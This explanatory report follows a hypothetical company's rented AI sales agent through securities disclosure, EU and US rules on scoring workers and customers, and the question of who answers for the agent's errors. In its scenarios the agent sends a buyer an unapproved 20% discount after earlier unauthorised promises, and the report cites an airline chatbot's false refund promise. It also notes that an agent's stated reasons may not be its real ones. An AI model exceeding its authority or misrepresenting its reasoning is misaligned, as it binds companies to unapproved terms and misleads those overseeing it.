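Dusza's question about suppliers matters to Brackwell because the company rents its agent. Brackwell can't inspect the vendor's controls itself, so it asks for an assurance report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on them. These are usually SOC (system and organization controls) reports, which follow AICPA standards. A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial statements, while a SOC 2 report covers matters such as security and confidentiality. A Type 1 report assesses the design of controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months. Brackwell wants a SOC 1 Type 2 report for ICFR, but a vendor that sells software to sales departments may have only a SOC 2.

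Even the right report may not cover the company's whole financial year. If it covers the 12 months to September 30 and Brackwell's year ends on December 31, nobody independent has tested the last three months. Vendors often fill this gap with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but the letter is only the vendor's own assurance. If the bad update in week five had come in the final quarter, the report would not have covered it.

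The report may also exclude the vendor's own suppliers. A CRM company that rents its language model from an AI laboratory can leave out the laboratory's controls, as long as the report discloses this. The accountant also assumes that customers carry out certain controls themselves, such as removing access for people who leave. Brackwell has to read the report's list of these controls and check that somebody carries out each one.

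Most importantly, an assurance report covers the vendor's procedures, not Brackwell's forecast. The accountant might confirm that the vendor tests and approves every new model before release. But the vendor could follow that procedure and still release a model that overstates Brackwell's win probabilities by five points, because its tests used other companies' deals. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, has the same limit. COSO suggests independent validation of the model in high-risk cases. For Brackwell, a backtest on its own past deals would be cheaper and more relevant.

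### Whether executives can certify what they can't inspect

Some people would object that better paperwork misses the point, because opaque agents weaken the certification itself. The argument has four steps:

1. An executive who certifies that controls work needs good grounds for believing it.
2. Having good grounds means understanding how a control could fail.
3. Nobody fully understands how an AI agent could fail. Its stated reasons may not be the real ones, it can act differently on the same inputs, and its vendor can change it overnight.
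4. An executive who relies on the agent therefore lacks good grounds, and investors should give the certificate less weight.

The usual reply is that executives have always relied on processes they can't inspect in full. Brackwell's finance chief has never known why one of the 20 sellers gives a deal 40% and another gives a similar deal 15%. Companies also depend on actuaries, outside valuers and payroll firms. American law requires only "reasonable assurance", which it defines as the level that would satisfy prudent officials in their own affairs. On this view, the second step is too strict, because testing a process's results can give a person good grounds for trusting it.

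This reply is right about the law, but the comparison with people has limits. Twenty sellers make partly different mistakes, while one model can make the same mistake on 200 deals. A change to the model can also alter all its forecasts overnight, whereas sellers don't all change their judgment at once. The finance chief can ask a seller which phone call or meeting an estimate is based on, but an agent's explanation of its reasons needs checking before anyone can use it. Past results are therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a stable team, unless the company tests the agent again after every change.

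Testing also works better for some tasks than for others. Brackwell learns each quarter how much revenue came in, so it will discover a badly wrong forecast, even if a small bias takes two years to confirm. Suppose the finance department also uses an agent to search signed contracts for unusual refund rights, which can change when Brackwell may count a sale as revenue. If the agent misses one, Brackwell won't find out until the customer asks for the money, perhaps years later. The argument against certification is much stronger for this task, and Brackwell should have a person read at least a random sample of the contracts.

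The argument therefore holds against executives who treat the agent's output as their only evidence, but not against those who check its results independently. Hohl's criticism would also apply to the first group. Auditors, too, face the temptation to rely too heavily on AI. King & Spalding report a warning by the PCAOB's acting chair that this could weaken auditors' scepticism and judgment. If Brackwell's auditor uses a similar model to check the agent's forecast, both models may make the same error, and the check would miss it.

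### Guidance and the safe harbour

Companies would publish few forecasts if investors could sue over every one that proved wrong. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 therefore created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as revenue guidance. It protects a company in private lawsuits in either of two situations:

- The company labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make the result differ.
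- The investors fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading.

The safe harbour doesn't cover forecasts inside the financial statements, so it wouldn't protect Brackwell's impairment estimate. It also doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, or cases brought by the SEC.

A standard paragraph of warnings may not be meaningful. In a 2015 case about Harman, a maker of car electronics, a federal appeals court held that warnings can't protect a company if they are misleading in light of what has already happened. If Brackwell warned that its forecasting model "may prove inaccurate" when its own tests showed that the forecasts had been five points too high for two years, it would be presenting a known fault as a possibility.

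It is harder to say what executives know when the system predicts a shortfall. Suppose Brackwell is about to publish guidance of $5.0 million, which matches the sellers' estimate, but the agent forecasts $4.6 million. If the agent is right on average, Brackwell still has about a one in four chance of reaching $5.0 million. An executive could reasonably trust the sellers instead, particularly if the agent's past forecasts were too low. If the agent forecasts $3.5 million, the chance is below 1%, and an executive can't honestly publish $5.0 million while believing the forecast.

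The presence of a number in a company's database doesn't by itself prove that an executive knew it. Investors' lawyers therefore try to show that executives saw the data, and records of who opened each forecast would help them. In a suit over the source of existing sales at the chip maker NVIDIA, investors relied on former employees who said the chief executive had reviewed internal data showing how much revenue depended on cryptocurrency miners. A federal appeals court let the case proceed in 2023, and the Supreme Court dismissed NVIDIA's appeal the next year without deciding it. For statements about the present, investors don't have to prove actual knowledge, since serious recklessness can be enough. An executive therefore gains little protection by not opening the agent's forecast, because most guidance comes with remarks about current business.

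Brackwell's finance team budgets on the 20th percentile of the forecast, $4.48 million, while the company tells investors to expect $5.0 million. A lawyer who found both figures might argue that management privately expected the lower one. Both are correct readings of the same forecast, but the company can show this only if the budget papers record at the time which percentile was used and why.

Disagreements between forecasts should be handled with the same care. Before each announcement, the finance analyst can write a one-page note with the agent's forecast, the sellers' forecast, the published figure and the reasons for any difference. Those reasons help show whether the published figure was an honest judgment. The finance chief could honestly prefer the sellers' figure because two buyers have since phoned to confirm their orders, but not if the only reason was that investors expected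 $5.0 million.

Brackwell would give investors more honest guidance by publishing a range. If deals are independent and the win probabilities are accurate, revenue should fall between $4.2 million and $5.8 million in four quarters out of five. If every pair of deals has a correlation of 0.02, the range widens to about $3.2 million to $6.8 million. Investors may dislike a range that wide, but a narrower one would overstate how precisely Brackwell can forecast its revenue.

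The agent's forecast can also fall after the announcement, as it did on the Tuesday it went from $5.0 million to $4.6 million. Courts differ on whether a company must update a forecast that was honest when made. Either way, the executives must not repeat the old figure once they no longer believe it, and they should take legal advice before the company or its insiders trade its shares. Most of that Tuesday's fall came from a changed instruction, not from customers, so the executives would first need to decide whether they believed the new figure.

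### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, is the best-known example of one forecast affecting a company's purchases, accounts and statements to investors. Zillow had long published automated estimates of house prices. In 2018 it began buying houses through Zillow Offers, making light repairs and reselling them. It had to decide what to pay for each house months before it knew the selling price, so its profit depended on forecasting prices accurately.

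In the first half of 2021, house prices rose faster than expected and Zillow sold many houses for more than it had forecast. It then bought houses much faster, and in the third quarter it bought 9,680 and sold 3,032. On October 18 it stopped signing new purchases for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of repairs and a shortage of capacity. On November 2 it announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected.

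A company can't value unsold stock above what it expects to receive for it after selling costs, so lowering a price forecast can force it to report a loss. When Zillow lowered its forecasts of selling prices, many of its houses were worth less than it had paid, and it wrote off $304 million in one quarter. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next. Zillow's shares fell by about 25% the day after it announced these losses, and its home-buying division lost $881 million before tax in 2021.

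The evidence is mixed on whether a bad algorithm was to blame for Zillow's failure in buying and reselling houses. Investors later alleged that managers had raised the model's suggested prices to buy more houses, under a plan known internally as "Project Ketchup". If so, the model's errors and the managers' changes both contributed. House prices were also exceptionally hard to predict during the pandemic. Opendoor, Zillow's main rival, stayed in the business and lost about $1.4 billion in 2022. Zillow's particular mistake may have been to expand quickly on the evidence of a few good months, when a rising market would have made almost any buying model look accurate.

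Shareholders sued Zillow in federal court in Seattle in November 2021. They claimed that Zillow had credited its good results to lasting improvements in pricing and operations, when rising house prices were a large part of the cause. They also claimed that Zillow had blamed the backlog in its October announcement and hidden the pricing problem. These claims were mostly about how Zillow had described present conditions, and the safe harbour for forecasts gives little protection to such statements.

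In December 2022 the judge in the Zillow case dismissed some claims and let others proceed, whereas the court in Unity's case eventually dismissed the whole suit. In August 2024 the judge allowed the Zillow case to proceed on behalf of everyone who had bought shares between August 5 and November 2, 2021, and Zillow appealed. Neither Zillow ruling settled whether the company had misled its investors.

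## Meeting the rules on scoring sales staff and customers

Besides the securities law that protects investors in Brackwell, other laws protect the people the agent evaluates. When the agent assigns a lead, it determines which seller can earn the commission. When it gives one seller's forecasts more weight than another's, it rates their judgment. It may also favour one individual over another when it chooses who gets an offer. The legal consequences depend heavily on whether the person affected is an employee, a consumer or somebody acting for a company.

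### How lead allocation changes pay

Ana and Ben, two of Brackwell's 20 sellers, work in its Munich office and are equally good at their jobs. Each quarter the agent divides 20 leads between them, ten each. Half of the 20 are promising, with a 40% chance of a $100,000 sale, and half are weaker, with a 10% chance. A sale earns the seller $5,000 in commission, so if the agent splits the promising leads evenly, Ana and Ben can each expect 2.5 sales and $12,500 a quarter.

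In the first quarter Ana makes three sales and Ben makes two. The difference is only luck, and two equally good sellers would finish with different totals nearly four times in five. But Brackwell has told the agent to favour sellers with high win rates, so it gives Ana seven of the ten promising leads in the second quarter and all ten in each quarter after that. The sales figures from the second quarter on are averages.

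| Quarter | Promising leads (Ana, Ben) | Sales (Ana, Ben) | Commission (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 3, 2 | $15,000, $10,000 |
| 2 | 7, 3 | 3.1, 1.9 | $15,500, $9,500 |
| 3 | 10, 0 | 4, 1 | $20,000, $5,000 |
| 4 | 10, 0 | 4, 1 | $20,000, $5,000 |

Ana earns $70,500 over the year and Ben $29,500. Brackwell gains nothing, because together they average five sales a quarter no matter how the agent divides the leads. By the end, Ana's win rate is 40% and Ben's is 10%, which a manager could easily take as proof that the agent was right about them.

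A fairer score compares each seller's sales with what their leads should have produced:

performance = sales made − sum of the win probabilities of the leads received

For the last quarter, the score is 4 − (10 × 0.4) = 0 for Ana and 1 − (10 × 0.1) = 0 for Ben. The score works only if the win probabilities don't depend on who receives the lead. Rezazadeh's models used each salesperson's past win rate as an input. A model like that would include Ben's record in the probabilities, so the score could no longer separate his performance from the quality of his leads.

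Sending the best leads to the best sellers makes sense if some sellers are better. If Ana won 45% of promising leads and Ben 40%, giving her all ten instead of five would earn Brackwell an extra $10,000 of margin a quarter. But to detect a difference that small, Brackwell would need about 1,500 promising leads for each of them, which would take 75 years at five a quarter. Even a gap between 40% and 20% would take about four years to detect. A ranking based on a few quarters mostly reflects luck and how leads were assigned earlier.

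### What the EU AI Act covers

Because Ana and Ben work in Munich, the EU's AI Act matters to Brackwell. The act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and its list of them includes systems intended to do any of the following at work:

- make decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal
- "allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics"
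- monitor and evaluate people's performance and behavior.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) explain that how lucrative assignments are distributed can affect workers' income and chances of promotion. They count performance ratings and responsiveness to customers as personal characteristics. Evaluating workers is a separate ground for classifying a system as high-risk, so a system can be high-risk even if its scores never affect anyone's pay.

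The act has four exceptions, which cover narrow procedural tasks, improvements to work a person has already finished, checks for patterns in past human decisions, and preparation for a later assessment. None applies if the system profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as performance at work. An agent that ranks sellers is profiling them, so it doesn't qualify for an exception. Brackwell can't avoid the high-risk classification by having one agent score sellers and another assign leads, because the European Commission would assess linked agents as a whole. Adding a human approver doesn't change the classification either, according to a law firm's summary, Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

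If the agent assigns leads by territory, sending Bavarian leads to Ana and Saxon leads to Ben, it is probably outside the high-risk category. The guidelines treat location and availability as objective criteria, provided they don't stand in for nationality or ethnicity. That would change if the agent guessed a buyer's origins from a surname and chose a seller with a similar background, or if it redrew the territories each quarter to reward good performers.

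The instruction to route leads by past success, which favoured Ana, makes the system high-risk under the draft guidelines. Their closest example is a law firm whose AI scores associates on billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to emails, then uses the scores to assign client work. A win rate describes the seller's own record, though it may also be an objective business figure, and in Ben's case it isn't a good measure of his ability. Brackwell could avoid the problem by rotating leads among available sellers.

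Scoring the bottling plant as a lead, based on its size and equipment, doesn't evaluate a worker. But Brackwell's AI does evaluate a worker if it uses the lead scores to judge how well Ben converts leads. Under the guidelines, the act's rule on credit scoring doesn't cover customer classification or personalised marketing unless the result helps assess a person's creditworthiness.

Some of Brackwell's own safeguards need the same scrutiny. An AI system that rates named sellers on their forecasts and overrides is evaluating workers. An analyst who averages Brier scores in a spreadsheet is probably not using an AI system as the act defines one. The guidelines also exclude a tool that compares a worker's sales with the company average and shows the result only to that worker, so Ana and Ben could use one to improve their forecasts.

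Since February 2025 the act has also banned systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An agent that analyzed Ben's voice on calls and reported that he sounded discouraged would probably break that ban. Inferring discouragement from his emails would not, because typed text isn't biometric data, but using that inference to rate him would still be high-risk.

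### Duties and dates

The high-risk rules for employment do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date as December 2, 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the change, citing late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The guidelines are also still a draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

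Once the rules apply, an employer that uses a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs. It must tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. If such a decision significantly harms a worker, they can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so the maximum for Brackwell would be about $600,000.

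The supplier, which the act calls the provider, has much heavier duties. It must manage risks throughout development, write detailed technical documentation, assess whether the system conforms to the act and register it. Brackwell could take on these duties by accident. Data Protection Report warns that a company can become a provider by building an agent for a high-risk purpose or using a general-purpose tool for one. A one-line instruction telling a rented agent to send the best leads to the best closers might be enough. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), normally obliges the original provider to help the new one with documents and technical access. The original provider need not help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. Brackwell should check for such a clause before anyone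 writes routing instructions.

The act's bans and its duty to support staff in learning about AI already apply. The 2026 amendment softened that duty from one to ensure that staff know enough. National employment law may also require Brackwell to consult a works council before it monitors sellers, regardless of when the EU rules take effect.

### Automated decisions and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, so Brackwell can't wait until December 2027 to deal with it. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. A company may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it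 must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Consent is a weak basis for decisions about Ben, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely.

The rule can still apply when a company buys a score from somebody else. In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a consumer loan. If the Court of Justice had ruled otherwise, the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender couldn't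 explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have been required to.

By the same reasoning, a lead score could be a decision if Brackwell automatically drops every lead below 5%. But Article 22 would apply only if being dropped significantly affected a person. European data protection authorities look for a lasting effect on someone's circumstances or choices, or for exclusion and discrimination, and they accept that targeted advertising usually has no such effect. A consumer who doesn't get a call about a new car can still phone the dealer. A score is much more likely to have a significant effect if it decides whether someone gets a loan, a flat or an electricity supply, or sets a price so high that the person can't buy.

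The customer's legal status matters too:

- A consumer has the full protection of the GDPR, including Article 22 where the effect is serious enough.
- A sole trader is also a natural person, so data about the business are usually personal data. If Brackwell's agent refused a self-employed mechanic permission to pay in instalments, the effect on the mechanic's livelihood might be significant, and the AI Act's credit-scoring rule might apply as well.
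- A company has no rights under the GDPR, but its employees do. The bottling plant's manager can ask what data Brackwell holds about them and object to direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose, and Brackwell must then stop.

Brackwell's sellers probably have the strongest claim. The agent's allocation of leads cut Ben's quarterly commission from an expected $12,500 to $5,000. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's automatic ride allocation as a decision that significantly affected drivers, partly because it influenced their income. The decision is no longer solely automated if a manager reviews each allocation rather than just clicking to approve it.

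### American state rules

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22. State rules on AI vary in how they cover workers or consumers, and ordinary discrimination laws also apply.

| Rule | Applies from | Whom it protects | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's civil rights regulations | October 1, 2025 | Job applicants and employees | No discriminatory automated decisions; employers keep the related records for four years |
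| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | January 1, 2026 | Job applicants and employees | No AI use with a discriminatory effect; employers must tell staff they use AI for employment decisions |
| Virginia's privacy law and similar laws elsewhere | 2023 in Virginia | Consumers, but not employees or business contacts | A right to opt out of profiling for important decisions, such as those on credit, housing or insurance |
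| Minnesota's privacy law | July 31, 2025 | Consumers, with similar exclusions | Also a right to question the result and learn the reason for it |
| California's privacy regulations on automated decisions | January 1, 2027, for existing systems | Consumers, employees and business contacts | Notice, access to information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out |

Illinois also forbids employers from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for protected groups. Brackwell can still draw sales territories in Chicago, but it should check whether the territories give sellers of one ethnic group the poorer areas.

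California's privacy regulations come closest to Ben's case, because their list of significant decisions includes assigning work to employees. They apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and they exclude advertising. Brackwell is probably too small to be covered, because its revenue is about $20 million a year and the threshold is about $26.6 million. However, a company of any size is covered if it buys, sells or shares data about 100,000 Californians. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 but then postponed it and began reconsidering its terms, so Brackwell should check the current text before it hires there.

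### A procedure for Brackwell

Brackwell can meet most of these rules with one procedure, which the system owner repeats whenever the agent's instructions change:

1. Classify each decision by whom it affects, where they are and which data it uses. Routing by territory needs a short note, while routing by past success needs a lawyer's approval or, preferably, a different rule.
2. Notify sellers before the agent assigns leads or rates their work. Customers should also know when they are dealing with an AI system, which EU law has required since August 2026 unless it is obvious.
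3. Explain individual decisions in terms of the facts used. In 2025 the Court of Justice considered an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a contract of €10 a month. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how her data had produced the score, and that a formula alone wouldn't do. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. Ben's explanation could be that he would have received five promising leads instead of none if the agent had ignored past win rates.
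4. Allow a challenge to someone who can change the result and doesn't benefit from it. If Ben is right, that person should correct his performance record as well as his next allocation.
5. Check outcomes by group at least once a year, starting with who received the promising leads.

Suppose eight of the 20 sellers are women and the agent assigns 400 promising leads in a year. An even allocation would give the women about 160, and chance would typically move that by about ten (√(400 × 0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 9.8). If they received 130, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Counting leads is a better test than comparing commissions, because luck in closing deals would hide much of the difference.

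Brackwell can usually make this comparison by sex or age with ordinary personnel data. Data on ethnicity, religion and health is more sensitive, and the GDPR restricts its use. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act allows companies to process such data to detect bias, but doesn't require them to. They may do so only if other data isn't enough, and under strict limits on access, sharing and storage.

A gap of 30 leads might come from two men with unusually good records, so the analyst should repeat the count without them. If the gap disappears, the preference for past winners is the likely cause. Brackwell may still have to change that preference, because a rule that unintentionally disadvantages women can be unlawful in Illinois or California.

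## Deciding who answers for a wrong decision

If Ben successfully challenges how the agent assigned his leads, Brackwell still has to decide who answers for the mistake. The manager who approved the allocation can blame the sales operations manager who wrote the instruction, who can blame the vendor. Aviso, which sells sales forecasting software, points out in *Who Owns the AI Running Your Pipeline?* that a company can't fire a language model for quoting an unauthorised discount. Brackwell should therefore agree on who answers for what before anything goes wrong.

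### Four meanings of "responsible"

A person can be responsible for a decision by doing the task, by having authority to change the system, by owing others an explanation of the result, or by bearing the loss. When a seller types a win probability into the CRM, the same person does most of these things. With an agent, they fall to different people:

| Party | Does the task | Can change the system | Explains | Bears the loss |
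|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Works leads and approves discounts on new deals | Overrides single estimates, with a reason | Its approvals and overrides | Lost commission |
| Sales operations | Writes the agent's instructions | Instructions, with a second approver | The purpose of each instruction | The cost of redoing the work |
| Finance | Sets the budget and prepares guidance | Chooses which forecast enters the budget | The published figure | Overspending and, for the finance chief, possible personal liability |
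| Technology | Runs access, backups and logs | Permissions and technical blocks | What the agent could reach and what it did | The repair bill |
| System owner | Arranges tests, monitoring and reviews | Can stop the agent or cut its authority | The agent's results as a whole | Pay and position, if the failure was avoidable |
| Vendor | Runs and updates the model | The model itself | What it changed and when | Damages, up to the contract's cap |
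| Board | Oversees management | Can order management to stop using the agent | How it kept watch, to shareholders | Rarely anything personal; shareholders bear the company's loss |

The table shows where the party that controls the system is not the one that bears the loss. The vendor can change every forecast overnight and risks little, while the system owner has to explain results that depend on the vendor's model.

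Aviso recommends two owners for each agent, one in the business who accepts the commercial risk and one who manages access and upgrades. This is sensible, but the business owner could be the head of sales, who has a sales commitment to meet. Brackwell's system owner reports to the chief operating officer instead. Aviso also attaches ownership to a post so that it passes to a successor. Otherwise, an agent may keep running for months after the person who built it has moved on. Brackwell does this too, and names the current holder and a deputy.

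### Who gets blamed in practice

Surveys from 2026 suggest that companies often blame their technology chiefs for AI errors. Call Centre Helper's *8×8 Finds 52% Blame CIOs for AI Errors* describes a July survey of 2,501 chief information and technology officers in five countries, commissioned by the communications company 8x8. Of the respondents, 52% said their company holds the chief information officer accountable when an AI agent makes an error. Another 16% named the head of customer service, and 6% named legal or compliance staff. The respondents may have overstated their share of the blame, since they were partly describing their own position. 8x8's chief executive told CIO Dive, a trade news site, that chief information officers often don't choose the vendors or set up the audit trail. Davison (2026), in *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales*, reports an IBM study in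 which two-thirds of information and technology chiefs said they answered for AI systems they didn't fully control.

Other surveys give different answers. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) cites studies that variously blamed the technology chief, the vendor and the board. Managers in a Wharton study were split, according to *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026). The question will probably come up more often as more companies let agents act autonomously. Only 17% of respondents in *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (Wharton and GBK Collective, 2026) said their companies already do.

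Estimates of how many companies have not settled who is accountable also vary. *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026) describes a Conference Board survey of 775 leaders in which 37% said the ownership of leadership decisions about AI was inconsistent or unclear. IBM's figure is seven in ten of 1,000 executives, but it covers governance that can't keep up as well as unclear decision rights and accountability, so more people would agree.

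Companies don't always decide who answers for an AI system's mistakes, even after one happens. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a survey of 3,221 executives at large organisations, 80% of whom said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year. Of those organisations, 40% changed their AI policy as a result. The others may have fixed the software or retrained staff. IBM paid for the survey and sells AI governance services.

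### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that a person who works with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation but harms the person.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, so the operators had to rely on readings from a tank, which misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. In another example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had failed to recognise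 her, Uber's system had disabled the car's own automatic braking, and the safety driver had been looking down. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The operator doesn't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and lawsuits targeted its manufacturer. Elish notes that months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software before the public heard about it, and that the operators could not have seen the fault. This gives Brackwell a good reason to read the audit trail before it names anyone responsible. Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common the pattern is.

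Inside companies, managers may also shift blame onto the machine. In a preliminary draft, *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,261 managers documents with planted errors, labelled as the work of an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. The labels made no clear difference overall. But among the 23% of managers whose organisations list AI agents on their organisation charts, the "AI employee" label moved about nine percentage points of responsibility away from the manager, mostly to the AI, and managers caught 16% fewer errors than with the "tool" label. This group had only about 290 people across the three labels, so the finding needs repeating. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* reports that one participant's colleagues would say "Kevin made a mistake" about an AI system. Brackwell can easily avoid the risk by listing the system owner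 on its chart and leaving the agent off.

Matthew Kropp of BCG, one of the experiment's authors, told Fortune (2026) that "some human person has to be responsible for that process", because nobody can hire, fire or review software. If Brackwell named nobody, each department could reasonably assume that another was watching. Elish's argument is compatible with this, since she objects to blaming people for what they couldn't control. A named owner is fair if the company gives that person enough control.

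### When blame is fair

Four conditions seem necessary before Brackwell blames someone for a decision they approved:

- **Information:** they could see the relevant evidence, including the agent's past errors.
- **Time:** their workload allowed a real check.
- **Competence:** they had the training to recognise the mistake.
- **Power to refuse:** they could say no without losing pay or needing permission from someone who wanted a yes.

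If a condition for holding someone responsible is missing, responsibility should pass to whoever could have supplied it. But senior staff can't escape responsibility by staying ignorant. A finance chief who could have asked for the test results but didn't has failed to use the information available. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) similarly argues that security chiefs' authority has to match their accountability.

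### Three wrong decisions

Suppose the agent asks to drop a car-parts maker with a 15% chance of bringing in $200,000 of margin, and a sales manager approves. The approval screen showed the summary "no buying intent", but the buyer had emailed to ask Brackwell to call in May. The manager had half an hour to clear 60 requests, or 30 seconds each, when a proper check takes three minutes. The manager could have caught this error only by neglecting other requests. Sales operations could have put the email on the screen, and the system owner could have shortened the queue. The system owner should answer for the $28,000 expected loss. If the manager had faced only six requests with the email in view, the manager should answer instead. A seller with no say in the decision also loses about $3,750 in expected commission.

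In the second case, the agent emails the bottling plant an offer of 20% off its $100,000 deal. The technology team could have blocked any email containing a price that the quoting software hadn't issued. The system owner has known about this gap since the agent made promises to four buyers, and should answer for leaving it open. If the owner had asked for a block and the technology team had never built it, the head of technology should answer instead. The vendor has to explain any change in the model's behavior, but Brackwell chose to let the agent write to customers about prices.

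Finally, suppose the finance chief publishes guidance of $6.0 million when an accurate forecast would be $5.0 million. By Brackwell's earlier estimate, planning on the extra $1.0 million costs it about $400,000. Backtests had shown that the model's win probabilities were five points too high. If the system owner passed on that result, the finance chief should answer for ignoring it. If the owner hid it, the owner should answer for that, but the finance chief still has to explain why nobody in finance checked the forecast independently. The finance chief and chief executive also certify the company's reports and can't transfer that duty to the system owner.

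### When an agent's promise binds the company

Brackwell may have to keep the promise of 20% off, even though nobody there approved it. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the chatbot linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew at full price and applied for the reduced fare six days after the first booking, and Air Canada refused.

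The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it had been careless in making the statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its representatives said, "including a chatbot". The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page more than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

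The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Business Law Today notes that the tribunal isn't itself a court. Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, calls the decision an incremental development of older law on automated tools. Air Canada also weakened its case by relying on contract terms it never submitted. But courts elsewhere have reached similar results. Two weeks later, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business-information website responsible for a false notice its software published about a company, even though no employee was involved.

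In the United States, every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act in some form. Under the Act, a person can make a contract with a company's software, and two companies' programs can make one with each other even if nobody reviews the terms. Whether the agent's email was an offer that the plant could accept still depends on ordinary contract law. A buyer generally can't enforce a price that it should have recognised as a mistake. If the agent had offered the software for $1,000, the plant probably couldn't enforce that price, but a 20% discount looks normal in a trade where Larkin found average discounts of over 30%.

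It is harder to say what a buyer should have recognised if the buyer is also a program. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court refused to cancel cryptocurrency trades made at about 250 times the market price. The court considered what the program's human author had known, and found that the author hadn't known of a mistake. The trading programs followed fixed rules, so the ruling gives less guidance on language models, whose makers can't foresee each offer.

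The loss depends on the type of claim. If the email and the plant's acceptance formed a contract, Brackwell has to sell for $80,000 and loses $20,000. If they didn't, the plant might still claim that it relied on a careless statement. For example, if it turned down a rival's $90,000 offer that has since expired and now has to pay Brackwell's full price, it loses $10,000. Brackwell can reduce the risk of forming a contract by stating in every message that only a signed order form binds it, though this would not necessarily defeat a claim based on the careless statement.

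### What Delaware expects of directors and officers

Many American companies, including Brackwell, are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have a duty of oversight. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings. In 2019 the state's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers have the same duty within their own areas and must report serious warnings upwards.

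These claims rarely succeed, because shareholders must prove bad faith. Courts are also reluctant to apply the duty to ordinary business risk. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed the claim that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the risk from bad mortgages. If a wrong forecast leads Brackwell to hire four unneeded installers, its directors almost certainly haven't breached this duty. They would be more likely to be held liable if they knew that the company was repeatedly giving investors false figures and did nothing.

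Separately, the business judgment rule protects honest decisions that turn out badly. Courts presume that directors were informed, acted in good faith and believed they were serving the company. Shareholders can overcome the presumption by showing gross negligence. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved the company's sale after a two-hour meeting and a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, without asking how he had arrived at the price. The court found them grossly negligent.

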